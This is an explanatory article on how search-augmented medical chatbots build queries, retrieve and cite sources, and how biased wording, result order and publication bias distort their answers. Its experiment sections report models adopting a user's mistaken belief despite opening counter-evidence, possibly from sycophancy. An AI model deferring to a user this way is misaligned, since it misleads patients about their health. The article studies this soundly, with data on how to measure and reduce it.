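# Bias and misinformation in medical language models that search: queries, retrieval and answers

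## How a medical language model searches and answers

A search-augmented model is a language model that retrieves documents, from the web or a fixed collection, before or while it answers a question. Many of the AI systems that answer questions about symptoms, drugs and treatments work this way, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the summaries above search-engine results, and specialist tools for doctors. The answer a patient gets depends on the search terms the system used, the documents it retrieved and how the model used them. Bias or false information can enter at any of these points, usually where the reader can't see it.

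Many people use AI chatbots for health questions. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults had done so in the past year. A West Health–Gallup poll from late 2025 found that about a quarter had done so in the past 30 days (PBS, 2026). In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey from June 2026, 25% of adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. All these figures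 include people whose answers came from the model without a search, so they are at best an upper bound on the use of search for health.

### Trained-in knowledge and its limits

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a "token"). Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, when its predictions are wrong. Facts that recur in the text affect the parameters, and the model can reproduce many of them later. Trained-in knowledge is what a model can state from training alone, without retrieval. Current models have a lot of it, and can write a fluent paragraph on melatonin without searching.

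A language model's trained-in knowledge stops where its training data ends. If a medical society revises a guideline the month after training ends, the revision is absent from the model's parameters. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 70 studies, gives the example of a user who asks about KP.3, a COVID-19 variant that had recently become dominant in the United States. A model whose training data ended before the variant spread has no information about it. On older topics, the model is more likely to give an answer that was correct until newer evidence superseded it, and that reads just like a current one.

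Models also hallucinate, or invent facts, for a different reason. Training rewards a model for producing a likely continuation of the text, which is usually true if the training text on the subject was plentiful and consistent. But the model still produces plausible text on subjects with little coverage, such as a rare drug interaction, and that text may include a dose that no trial used or a journal article that does not exist. Developers can reduce hallucination, but not eliminate it, by training a model to admit more often that it lacks an answer.

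Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to help with both problems. The system retrieves passages and adds them to the model's input so that the answer can draw on them. A model alone draws its answer *y* to a question *q* from a probability distribution p(*y* | *q*), while a model with retrieval draws it from p(*y* | *q*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ), where the *d*'s are the retrieved passages. The parameters that define p are the same in both cases, so when a guideline changes, someone can replace a document without retraining the model. But the model also keeps what it learned in training, which can fill gaps in the passages or conflict with them. The evidence on whether retrieval makes answers more accurate on balance is mixed.

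### One question from start to finish

For example, a user might ask, "Does melatonin help with jet lag?" The queries and pages below are made up, but the steps are ordinary.

People tend to be brief with chatbots. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected 11,000 real health conversations in English from public logs of chatbot use. The average message was 24 tokens long, and in 55% of the conversations the user sent only one message. The system therefore often has only an incomplete opening question to work from. The traveller's six-word question omits the direction of travel, the number of time zones, the dose and any other medicines they take. The traveller may not know which of these details matter.

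The next step, query construction, turns the question into search terms. In the simplest designs, the question itself is the query. Chatbots usually rewrite it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into "one or more targeted queries" when it uses outside search providers. An older version of that help text, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search*, gives the example of a biotech researcher asking about cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on certain immune cells. For the melatonin question, a model might write "melatonin jet lag randomised trial" or "best melatonin dose jet lag", and the user may never learn which one the system sent. The first query would tend to bring up journal abstracts, while the second, which is worded as if melatonin works, would tend to bring up travel advice and supplement shops.

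The query goes to a retriever, the component that scores documents against a query and returns a ranked list. If the system has its own collection, software splits each document into segments in advance, and an encoder model turns every segment into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The encoder then converts each incoming query too, and the retriever returns the segments whose vectors lie nearest. A web chatbot instead relies on a search engine, which may belong to another company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* states that searches from business and education accounts may go to Microsoft's Bing. In that case, the company that makes the chatbot may have little control over how its sources rank.

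Only the top entries in the list, perhaps five or ten, move on to the next step, so a careful review of the melatonin trials has no effect on the answer if it is ranked fortieth.

A search at first returns only a little text from each source. In *How does AI chat change search*, an experiment that compared a conventional search page with a chatbot, each result consisted of a title, a web address and a "query-biased text snippet", which is the usual format. A snippet is a short extract, and "query-biased" means that the search engine picks the extract for its fit with the query. A model may write its answer from snippets alone. For a report of a melatonin trial, the snippet could easily be a sentence from the introduction that calls melatonin a popular remedy for jet lag, when the trial's finding is several pages further on.

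A medical language model may open some of the pages its search returns. Software then downloads the text, strips out menus and advertisements, and cuts the rest into passages, because a model's input has a limited length and long inputs cost more to process. If a journal article is behind a paywall, the software may get only the abstract.

The chosen passages go into the model's input along with the question, any earlier conversation and the developer's instructions, which might ask for a short answer with a source for each claim. The model then predicts its answer from all of this text, one token at a time. Selecting, weighing and combining the material is called synthesis. A disagreement between retrieved documents, or between a document and trained-in knowledge, is called a knowledge conflict, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the answer will follow the better evidence. Suppose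 the passages are a review that favours melatonin, a small trial that found no effect and a retailer's product page. The model might write "Yes, melatonin can help with jet lag" and attach a link. The user would read the same sentence whether the model based it on the review, on the retailer's page, or on trained-in knowledge and then added a link it hadn't used.

### Fixed collections, single searches and agents

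Systems differ in what they search and how often. The most controlled arrangement is a fixed medical collection, such as abstracts from PubMed (the US government's index of biomedical literature), a set of guidelines or a shelf of textbooks. Amugongo and colleagues describe several, including one with guidance on liver diseases, ChatENT, with open-access material on ear, nose and throat medicine, and Almanac, with general clinical knowledge. The builders choose the documents, so they can exclude the supplement retailer, but they must also keep the collection complete and current. A gap can be hard to notice because a retriever that ranks documents by closeness always has a closest one. If the collection contains nothing on jet lag, the melatonin question may bring back a chapter on insomnia, unless the designers have set a minimum score.

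In a single round of open-web search, the system sends one or more queries, takes the top results and writes its answer. It can't search again if the queries were poor. Searching the open web covers a very wide range of sources and picks up new material quickly, but it also exposes the model to whatever anyone has published.

An agent here is a model that searches repeatedly and chooses which pages to open. It might search for melatonin trials, open a review, see a warning about blood thinners, search for that interaction, and stop when it has enough for an answer. Because each query depends on the results of earlier ones, an agent can recover from a bad first search, but a bad first result can also skew many later queries. Tracing an error in a single answer may therefore involve checking dozens of queries and pages.

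Real products mix these arrangements. A common compromise is web search restricted to an allowlist, a list of approved sites.

### Tools in current use

Search summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews, reach people who did not choose to consult a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (February 2026), 60% of US adults reported reading them. That figure covers summaries on all topics, not only health.

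General chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, can answer from what they learned in training or search the web first. Since July 2026, ChatGPT users in the United States have also been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data. With the traveller's permission, ChatGPT could then use their list of medicines to answer a question about melatonin. This adds another source of outdated information, as OpenAI warns that a medicine may remain on the list after the person has stopped taking it.

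Clinicians have separate products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a free service for verified US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, with a "trusted clinical search" that can draw on peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and public health guidance. The model, rather than the clinician, picks the sources for each question. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* cites a company spokesperson as saying that the web part of the search is limited to trusted sources such as the Food and Drug Administration and major medical societies. The service also has a deep research mode, which reviews the literature and returns a report with citations. Such modes are the most familiar example of agents that search.

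Hospitals and other organisations can buy a related product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reported an upgrade to its clinical search in November 2026 and a plugin for UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher of a reference work many doctors already use. A competitor, OpenEvidence, has gone further in showing how good its sources are. In July 2026 it introduced EvidenceGrade, which applies GRADE, a standard framework for rating medical evidence, to the literature in real time (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). A ranked list does not show how strong the evidence is, since a document with weak evidence can still match a query closely.

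It is hard to tell how many clinicians use AI search tools. Ophthalmology Times' *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for clinicians* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 72% of physicians used AI in 2026, up from 48% in 2025, but the survey covers all kinds of AI.

### What a citation shows

Most of these tools attach citations to their answers, which are a large part of their appeal. Each citation links part of the answer to a source. Some systems have the model write the link as it composes the sentence, while others use separate software to match finished sentences to passages. Both methods can match a sentence to the wrong source.

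A citation is supported if the linked page makes the same claim as the sentence citing it. Suppose an answer includes the sentence "Melatonin reduces jet lag after eastward flights" and links to a study of shift workers who took melatonin to fall asleep. The citation is unsupported, even though the study comes from a real journal and concerns melatonin, but the sentence may still be true. If the link instead led to a supplement retailer's page that made exactly this claim, the citation would be supported but would give the reader very little reason to believe the claim. Support doesn't establish that the page is right or up to date, or that the search found no documents that disagreed.

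Products for clinicians make sources somewhat easier to judge. ChatGPT for Healthcare lists the title, journal, authors and publication date of each source, so a doctor can see when the source for a claim is a twenty-year-old paper. But the doctor still has to open the paper to check whether it contains the claim. In its help text for ordinary web search, OpenAI also advises users to open the sources and warns that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

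Few people seem to check chatbots' health answers against other sources. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 cross-checked the information, and 30 followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media, which suggests that some users read chatbot answers without acting on them. The group was small, though, and habits may have changed since. In KFF's 2026 poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. The figure was 69% among those who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among those who did so occasionally or never. The poll did not test whether confident respondents were any better at telling true from false.

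## What counts as bias, and how to trace it to a stage

In medical research, bias means systematic error, though people sometimes call any wrong answer from a chatbot biased. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, distinguishes bias from imprecision in its handbook. Repeating a biased study many times gives the wrong answer on average, while the results of a study that is only imprecise scatter around the right one. Aronson, in *A Word About Evidence*, defines bias as a systematic distortion that makes an effect look larger or smaller than it probably is. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction between systematic and random error for AI systems.

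Directional bias is error that leans consistently one way. Suppose two search-augmented models each answer 100 questions about whether a treatment works, and each gets 20 wrong. The first overstates the benefit 10 times and understates it 10 times. The second overstates it 18 times and understates it twice. Both are 80% accurate. But if an overstatement scores +1, an understatement −1 and a correct answer 0, the first model averages 0 and the second +0.16. People who rely on the second will tend to take treatments that help less than they expect. (Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 about once in 2,500 sets of twenty errors. A split of 13 to 7 or worse would turn up about a quarter of the time, so it would be weak evidence of bias.)

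Any claim of directional bias has to specify the direction. A model that always agreed with its user would overstate a drug's benefit when the user was enthusiastic about the drug and understate it when the user was sceptical. Those errors could cancel out when measured by how much benefit the model reports, even though they all lean towards agreement with the user.

"Bias" has a different meaning in discrimination law, where it can describe a decision that treats someone less favourably because of their race or sex. A system that consistently underestimated women's risk of a heart attack could be biased in both senses.

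### Misinformation and manipulation

The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) defines misinformation about science as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The definition leaves out intent because intent belongs to the person who shares a claim and is hard to establish once many people have shared it. Disinformation is then misinformation that people spread knowing it is false. Some organisations use the words differently. WHO's *Addressing mpox misinformation*, for example, uses "misinformation" only for false information spread unintentionally.

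The definition that leaves out intent suits search better, because a false page does the same damage to an answer whether its author was mistaken or lying. The words "at the time" also matter, because evidence can change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers did not know whether hydroxychloroquine worked as a treatment, but within months studies showed that it did not. A model that retrieves a hopeful article from the first weeks and repeats it as current gives the user misinformation, even if the article was a fair account when it appeared.

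Deliberate manipulation is an attempt to change what a system retrieves or answers for the manipulator's own ends. It often, but not always, relies on false material. A melatonin retailer could publish forty accurate pages about the one trial that favours its product and crowd less favourable trials out of the search results. Conversely, a blogger who misreads a trial in good faith spreads misinformation without manipulating anything.

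### Three hard cases

A search that accurately reflects the published literature can still mislead if that literature is skewed. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* describes the best-known example, in which Turner and colleagues compared antidepressant trials published in journals with the records of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, which had negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, and 11 of the 14 that were published were presented as positive. A reader of the journals would therefore find 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, compared with the 51% that the FDA judged positive.

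Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, offer a way to divide up the responsibility. They studied political searches on Twitter and gave each post a score *s* for its leaning. For a query with *n* relevant posts, they defined:

- input bias = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*, the average over everything relevant, before ranking
- output bias = the average of B(1), B(2), …, B(*r*), where B(*i*) is the mean score of the top *i* results
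- ranking bias = output bias − input bias

The second formula gives more weight to results near the top. If three results score +1, 0 and −1, in that order, their plain average is 0. But B(1) = 1, B(2) = 0.5 and B(3) = 0, so the output bias is 0.5, all of it from the ranking. Reversing the order gives −0.5.

A search engine that returned journal articles on antidepressants in random order would have no ranking bias on average, but its results would still be far too favourable to the drugs. A better ranker can't correct the resulting bias in the answer unless the collection also includes the regulator's records. A model can't correct it by discounting every published result by the same amount either, because the inflation varies by drug. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, which compared four newer drugs, found an effect size for vilazodone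 of 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in FDA data, while for two of the other drugs the figures were virtually the same.

The Twitter method treats zero as neutral, which makes sense in a two-party contest, but in medicine the right comparison is with the weight of the evidence. If a drug works well, most of the good studies should favour it, so an evenly split list of results would be a distortion.

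In the second hard case, a search returns a balanced list and the model reads only one side. Any bias then enters when the model opens pages or writes the answer, not during retrieval. But ignoring one side is sometimes correct. The evidence is decisively against the claim that vaccines cause autism, so a model that gave both sides equal weight would mislead its user. In contrast, the National Academies committee noted that the data can support starting breast screening at either 40 or 50, depending on how one weighs missed cancers against overdiagnosis. A model that read only the case for 40 would leave out something the user needs. So one-sided reading is a bias when the model's selection doesn't match the strength of the evidence, and we can't determine that by counting the pages on each side.

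The third case is a correct answer from a bad source. A model reads a supplement shop's page and tells the traveller, correctly, that melatonin can help with jet lag. The answer contains no misinformation and would pass an accuracy test. Relying on the shop is still unsafe, because it would probably also recommend its products for conditions they don't help. To find out whether the model favours sellers, a tester needs to ask many questions, including some that sellers get wrong, and record what the model read.

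### The chain from search to answer

When a user starts from a false belief, the correction depends on counter-evidence, meaning retrievable material that contradicts the starting belief of the user or the model. The system has to retrieve it, open it and use it correctly. Writing R, O and U for those three events, the probability that all of them happen is

P(R, O and U) = P(R) × P(O | R) × P(U | R and O)

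where the vertical bar means "given that". Here is an invented example with two systems and 100 questions, each from a user with a false belief. For simplicity, neither system can give the right answer without opening counter-evidence. The percentages are shares of the row above.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 |
| Counter-evidence retrieved | 50 (50%) | 90 (90%) |
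| Counter-evidence opened | 45 (90%) | 72 (80%) |
| Counter-evidence used correctly | 36 (80%) | 36 (50%) |

Both systems are 36% accurate. System A's errors come mostly from failing to find the evidence, while system B usually finds it but answers wrongly half the time after opening it. If a developer raised A's retrieval rate to 90% and the other rates held, A's accuracy would rise to about 65%. Perfect retrieval would raise B's accuracy only to 40%. B would improve more, to 58%, if it answered correctly 80% of the time after opening the evidence, as A does.

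The other rates may not hold, though. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that retrieval quality and answer quality do not always rise together, possibly because extra passages make it harder for a model to pick out the right one. Real systems can also answer correctly in other ways, such as from trained-in knowledge or a snippet that happens to help. If system A answered 20 of its 55 remaining questions correctly from trained-in knowledge, its accuracy would rise to 56% without any improvement in its search.

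The stages differ slightly between designs. Many RAG systems never open a page, so their middle step is putting retrieved passages into the model's input. *A Systems-Level Analysis* calls it a "packing failure" when the passage with the answer is left out, and separates this from retrieval and generation failures. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts scored evidence retrieval, evidence selection and the final response separately for medical answers.

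### Changing one thing at a time

Stage counts show where a system loses evidence, but not why. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested how well the mistake can be found by reading the log of a failed search. They planted a known fault, such as irrelevant documents or a false claim, at one step of a search and let the agent carry on. In their main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered general-knowledge questions that took three linked searches. It still got the right answer more than 80% of the time, so a visible fault in a log often has no effect on the answer. In the 100 runs that failed, a language model that read the log and knew the correct answer picked the right step only 29 times. A method that repaired one step at a time and checked whether the answer changed picked it 41 times, but it could also go wrong when later searches had already built on the fault.

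A paired contrast avoids some of this guesswork. The experimenter runs the same question twice, changes one thing before the search starts, and holds everything else fixed, including the documents, the model and the number of searches allowed. For *n* questions, the effect is

Δ = (1/*n*) × Σ [Z(changed) − Z(original)]

where Z is 1 if some outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that adding a false belief to 200 questions turns 40 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. Then Δ = (10 − 40)/200, a loss of 15 percentage points. Because each question serves as its own comparison, a difference in difficulty between two sets of questions can't explain the result. Z can also stand for "retrieved counter-evidence" or "opened counter-evidence", which gives a separate effect for each stage.

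### An experiment with fictional worlds

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, Z.AI and MiniMax with paired contrasts. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents about its people and events, so that the models could not answer from what they had learned in training. A typical question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Each model had a keyword search tool that returned up to three titles with snippets, and a second tool that opened one document in full. Both kinds of tool call counted towards a fixed limit, after which the model had to answer.

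None of the questions was medical, and the typical document was 17 or 18 words long. A model that misreads a document that short might do worse with a forty-page guideline, or the extra context might help it. Because the facts were invented, the test also doesn't measure how a model responds when its training data contradicts a user's false belief, which matters in medicine.

In the first experiment, Xiao and Yu tested the effect of the order of results. The first page always held one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer and one neutral document. Models could make three calls, enough to search once and open two documents. Xiao and Yu swapped the documents supporting the right and wrong answers and changed nothing else. Putting the wrong-supporting document first raised adoption of the wrong answer in nine models, by between 7.6 points (GLM-5) and 66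 points (MiniMax M2.5). For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell even the direction of the effect.

GLM-5's small effect is less reassuring than it looks, because the model declined to choose an answer in 89% of trials. The models went wrong at different stages. When the document supporting the wrong answer was ranked first, Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in 58 trials and never adopted the wrong answer in those trials. When it didn't open that document, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax opened the document supporting the right answer in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

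Order mattered much less when the models received all the evidence documents in full and did not have to search. Xiao and Yu detected an order effect in only one model under this condition, Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points. This does not show that searching itself caused the difference, because the models also saw full texts instead of nine-word snippets, had no budget to manage, and received the remaining documents in shuffled order. Supplying every document in full is also hard in medicine, where the relevant documents may run to thousands of pages.

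A second experiment, with 12 calls, tested whether earlier failed work makes a model persist with an unproductive line of search. Xiao and Yu gave nine of the models a record of ten failed search steps, a record of the same length about irrelevant matters, or no record. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every trial with no record, in 87% of trials with the irrelevant record, and in 23.5% with the record of failed steps. The length of the record therefore accounts for 13 percentage points of the drop and its content for the other 63.5. Content had smaller effects on seven other models, from 3.6 to 17.4 points, and none on MiniMax. Telling a model that somebody else had done the failed work made no detectable difference.

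### What a wrong hypothesis does to a search

The third experiment most closely resembles a patient who arrives with a mistaken belief. In one version of each question, the user asked who wrote a work. In the other, the user also named the wrong author, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Three documents supported each candidate, and the model could make up to eight calls. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, from adding the wrong name. Fable 5 is absent, again because of missing responses.

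| Model | Accuracy | Counter-evidence retrieved | Counter-evidence opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

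Luna failed early, retrieving counter-evidence for 76% of the plain questions but only 20.5% of those with the wrong name. Qwen3-Next usually still retrieved the counter-evidence but did not open it. Haiku 4.5 retrieved and opened it about as often as it did for the plain questions, but then answered wrongly more often. The changes in the last three rows are too small to count as effects.

When Luna opened counter-evidence, it adopted the wrong answer in 19% of the 151 trials without the planted name and in 12% of the 41 trials with it. The rate may be lower with the name because the questions on which Luna still found counter-evidence despite this false hint were easier. The table therefore gives changes over all the paired questions, rather than over those that reached a given stage.

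It is also unclear why Luna retrieved so little. The share of its queries that contained the wrong candidate's name rose from 14% to 79%, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words. A model that searched for the name to check it would therefore get similar one-sided results to one looking for support. Xiao and Yu can't separate these two explanations, and the drop might be smaller with a retriever that matches meaning instead of words. The later failures also have more than one possible explanation. A model that reads the counter-evidence and still sides with the user may be weighing it badly, trusting the user as a source, or agreeing to please (sycophancy). Some deference is useful, since accuracy rose by between 2 and 30.5 points when the user named the correct author.

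### Telling a model to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu then tried two instructions on six of the models, with the wrong name still in the question. One told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. It raised Sol's accuracy by 40 points, nearly as much as the wrong name had lowered it, and Luna's by 30. Both models retrieved far more counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next gained 23 points and opened counter-evidence more often by almost the same amount. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points but opened counter-evidence only slightly more often, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used what it read.

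The other instruction was to open at least one source for each candidate the model had seen. It had less effect on all four of these models, and almost none on Qwen3-Next. One likely reason is that a model can fully comply after a search that finds only one candidate.

Other work also suggests that such prompts can help. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models guess a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing examples and learning whether each one fitted. The models tended to propose examples that would confirm their current guess. Telling them to try to disprove that guess raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%. The task involved no documents, so the result is evidence about how models test a hypothesis, not about how they search or read.

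MiniMax M2.5 performed worse under both of Xiao and Yu's instructions. When it was told to look for evidence against its hypothesis, it opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A developer who tracked only how often the model opened opposing documents would have recorded an improvement. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and it is still unclear whether the best instruction for a model depends on the stage at which it fails.

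## How the wording of a question steers the search

In Xiao and Yu's tests, a wrong name in the question changed which documents some models retrieved. The wording of ordinary health questions can also change the results, because a retriever looks for documents that resemble the query. People use "leading" or "biased" for four different things in such questions, each of which affects the search in a different way.

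A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) gives the example "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" and pairs it with the neutral "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" A search for the harms of watermelon seeds favours pages that describe harms over a page that explains that the seeds pass through the digestive system, even though that page contains the correction.

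A one-sided question assumes nothing false but asks for only part of the evidence. Moderate caffeine intake can have health benefits, and a page that lists them may be entirely accurate. But someone who searches for "caffeine health benefits" will probably see few pages about insomnia.

A user can also state a belief and still ask an open question, as in "I'm fairly sure melatonin prevents jet lag, but does it?" On an ordinary search engine, the belief becomes part of the query. A chatbot can leave it out and search for melatonin trials. The belief then doesn't affect which documents the chatbot retrieves, though it may still affect the answer.

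A model that writes its own query can add a slant, for example by searching for "best melatonin dose jet lag", which assumes that melatonin works. It can also remove a slant, for example by turning a request for melatonin's benefits into a search for evidence on both sides.

Sycophancy is a separate problem from a slanted search, because a model can agree with the user without searching. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes slanted search terms, which filter existing pages, from language models, which generate new text on demand. A reader usually can't tell from the answer whether the wording slanted the search or the model simply agreed with the user, but an experimenter can by comparing answers to two wordings of the question while keeping the documents the same.

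### How people word health questions

Leading questions are common in conversations with chatbots. Paruchuri and colleagues found them in about 23% of the messages that asked about treatments. A typical one asks whether a particular drug will work for the user's condition, instead of asking which drug would be best. Many are harmless, because the drug may well be the right one. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of these messages. One judged that 26 asked about inappropriate treatments and the other judged that 28 did, but they agreed on only 18. Some users asked what dose to take of a herb or supplement that is not an accepted treatment.

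*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how beliefs affect search terms and how search terms affect beliefs. In one, 768 people rated their views on six topics, including the health effects of caffeine, and wrote search terms to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis then rated which way each term leaned. A quarter of the caffeine terms leaned towards benefits or risks, but the correlation between a term's lean and its writer's belief was weak (*r* = 0.13). The correlation was stronger (*r* = 0.34) among 713 other people who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded their search to confirm what they already believed, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

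### From search terms to beliefs

Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of search terms by assigning them at random. People who searched Google for the health benefits of caffeine later rated it 5.06 on a seven-point scale, where higher meant healthier. Those who searched for its risks rated it 3.51, and those who searched for both rated it 4.43. In a follow-up, 251 people saw identical results but believed they came from different search terms. Ratings did not differ between the groups, so the effect came from the pages and not from the words "benefits" and "risks".

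The search also affected what people did. In a laboratory study of 346 students, 52% of those who had searched for benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

These experiments show the effect of using a slanted term, but not how much such terms contribute to people keeping their existing beliefs. In another study, people searched for information about caffeine in their own words, and they kept their views mostly for reasons other than the slant of their search terms. A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards, and the direction of the search term accounted for only about 0.045 points of that. When everyone had to search for both benefits and risks, the 0.64 fell to 0.55.

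Leung and Urminsky also replaced the Google results with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, which did not search. People's beliefs still moved in the direction of the question they had been assigned, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The answer about caffeine's benefits, for example, included a warning about insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Ending a one-sided answer with a balancing sentence may therefore do little to prevent this shift in beliefs.

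Caffeine suits this kind of experiment because it has both benefits and risks, and few people feel strongly about it. The effect may be smaller on topics where people resist changing their minds, or where nearly every page gives the same answer.

### Searching for a disputed illness

In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how wording affects two products that search and then write an answer, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. They sent each 178 queries, 39 about 13 disputed conditions and 139 about 28 medical procedures. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its labels.

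The disputed conditions were diagnoses that the medical literature largely treats as controversial. When the query was just the condition's name, every answer mentioned the controversy. When the query was for the condition's symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists, 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's mentioned the controversy. With only 13 conditions, the difference between the two products may be due to chance, but both fell well below 100%.

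Better retrieval would not have fixed every answer. For a query about "Schoenfeld's Syndrome", the sources mentioned the controversy, but the answer listed the symptoms without mentioning it.

For the procedures, Wong and colleagues asked both why each one was safe and why it was dangerous, and compared the pages that the two answers cited. They used Jaccard similarity, which for two lists *A* and *B* is

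J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

or the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose each answer cites ten pages and three of them appear on both lists. The lists then contain 17 different pages, and the similarity is 3/17, or about 0.18. If they shared five pages, it would be 5/15, or 0.33. The averages were 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, so most of the sources changed with the wording.

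Some of that change is reasonable, since the questions ask for different things, and search results can vary even when the wording stays the same. But a patient who asks why a hysterectomy is dangerous is probably deciding whether to have one, and needs to know both the risks and the benefits. Even when the two answers cited the same page, they drew on very different parts of it. A system asked why a double mastectomy is safe, or why it is dangerous, might cite the same balanced document both times but use only the points that fitted the question.

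Answers to questions about a procedure's complications listed them, usually without indicating how rare they were. Google's answers gave complication rates for 4% of these questions and Perplexity's for 5%. Google's mentioned the procedure's benefits for 6% and Perplexity's for 10%. Even if every item on such a list is correct, the reader can't tell whether a complication affects one patient in 20 or one in 20,000.

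Ambiguous wording also caused problems. A search for "most common cancer millennial" returned cancers that are overrepresented in that generation compared with others, not the ones its members get most often.

These results describe systems about two years old. Perplexity ran on a version of Llama 3.1, and both companies have changed their products since. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) later found no evidence of confirmation bias in AI Overviews on pregnancy and baby care, based on whether the sentiment of the answer matched that of the query. Google may have reduced the problem, or these topics may have more settled answers. The finding doesn't directly contradict Wong and colleagues, because an answer can list symptoms in a neutral tone and still leave out that doctors dispute the illness.

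### The queries that models write

A chatbot that writes its own queries could in principle avoid the user's slant. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' messages were longer than 20 words, while almost all the chatbots' queries were shorter than 15. The chatbot therefore has to leave out much of what the user wrote, and what it leaves out might be an unfounded hunch or an important symptom.

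The words in a model's first query came from the user's latest message in about 30% of cases and from the conversation history in about 80% (the two overlap). A belief the user mentioned several messages earlier can therefore still reach the search engine. Later queries took more of their words from earlier results and became more specific about dates, places and names. This helps in tracking down a fact, but if the first results were one-sided, a more specific query could take the search further in the same direction.

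Amani and colleagues measured how specific the queries were but not whether they were slanted, and their conversations covered all subjects. Xiao and Yu found slanted queries in their fictional worlds, where GPT-5.6 Luna put the user's wrong guess into most of its searches. A model can also remove a slant. Leung and Urminsky saw an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing change "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". But Bing did not do this consistently, and when they repeated their caffeine experiment with it, people's beliefs again followed the wording.

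Models often answer without searching. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of 1,000 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of the same prompts. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, health questions led to a search less often than travel questions. When a model doesn't search, any effect of the wording has to come from the model itself.

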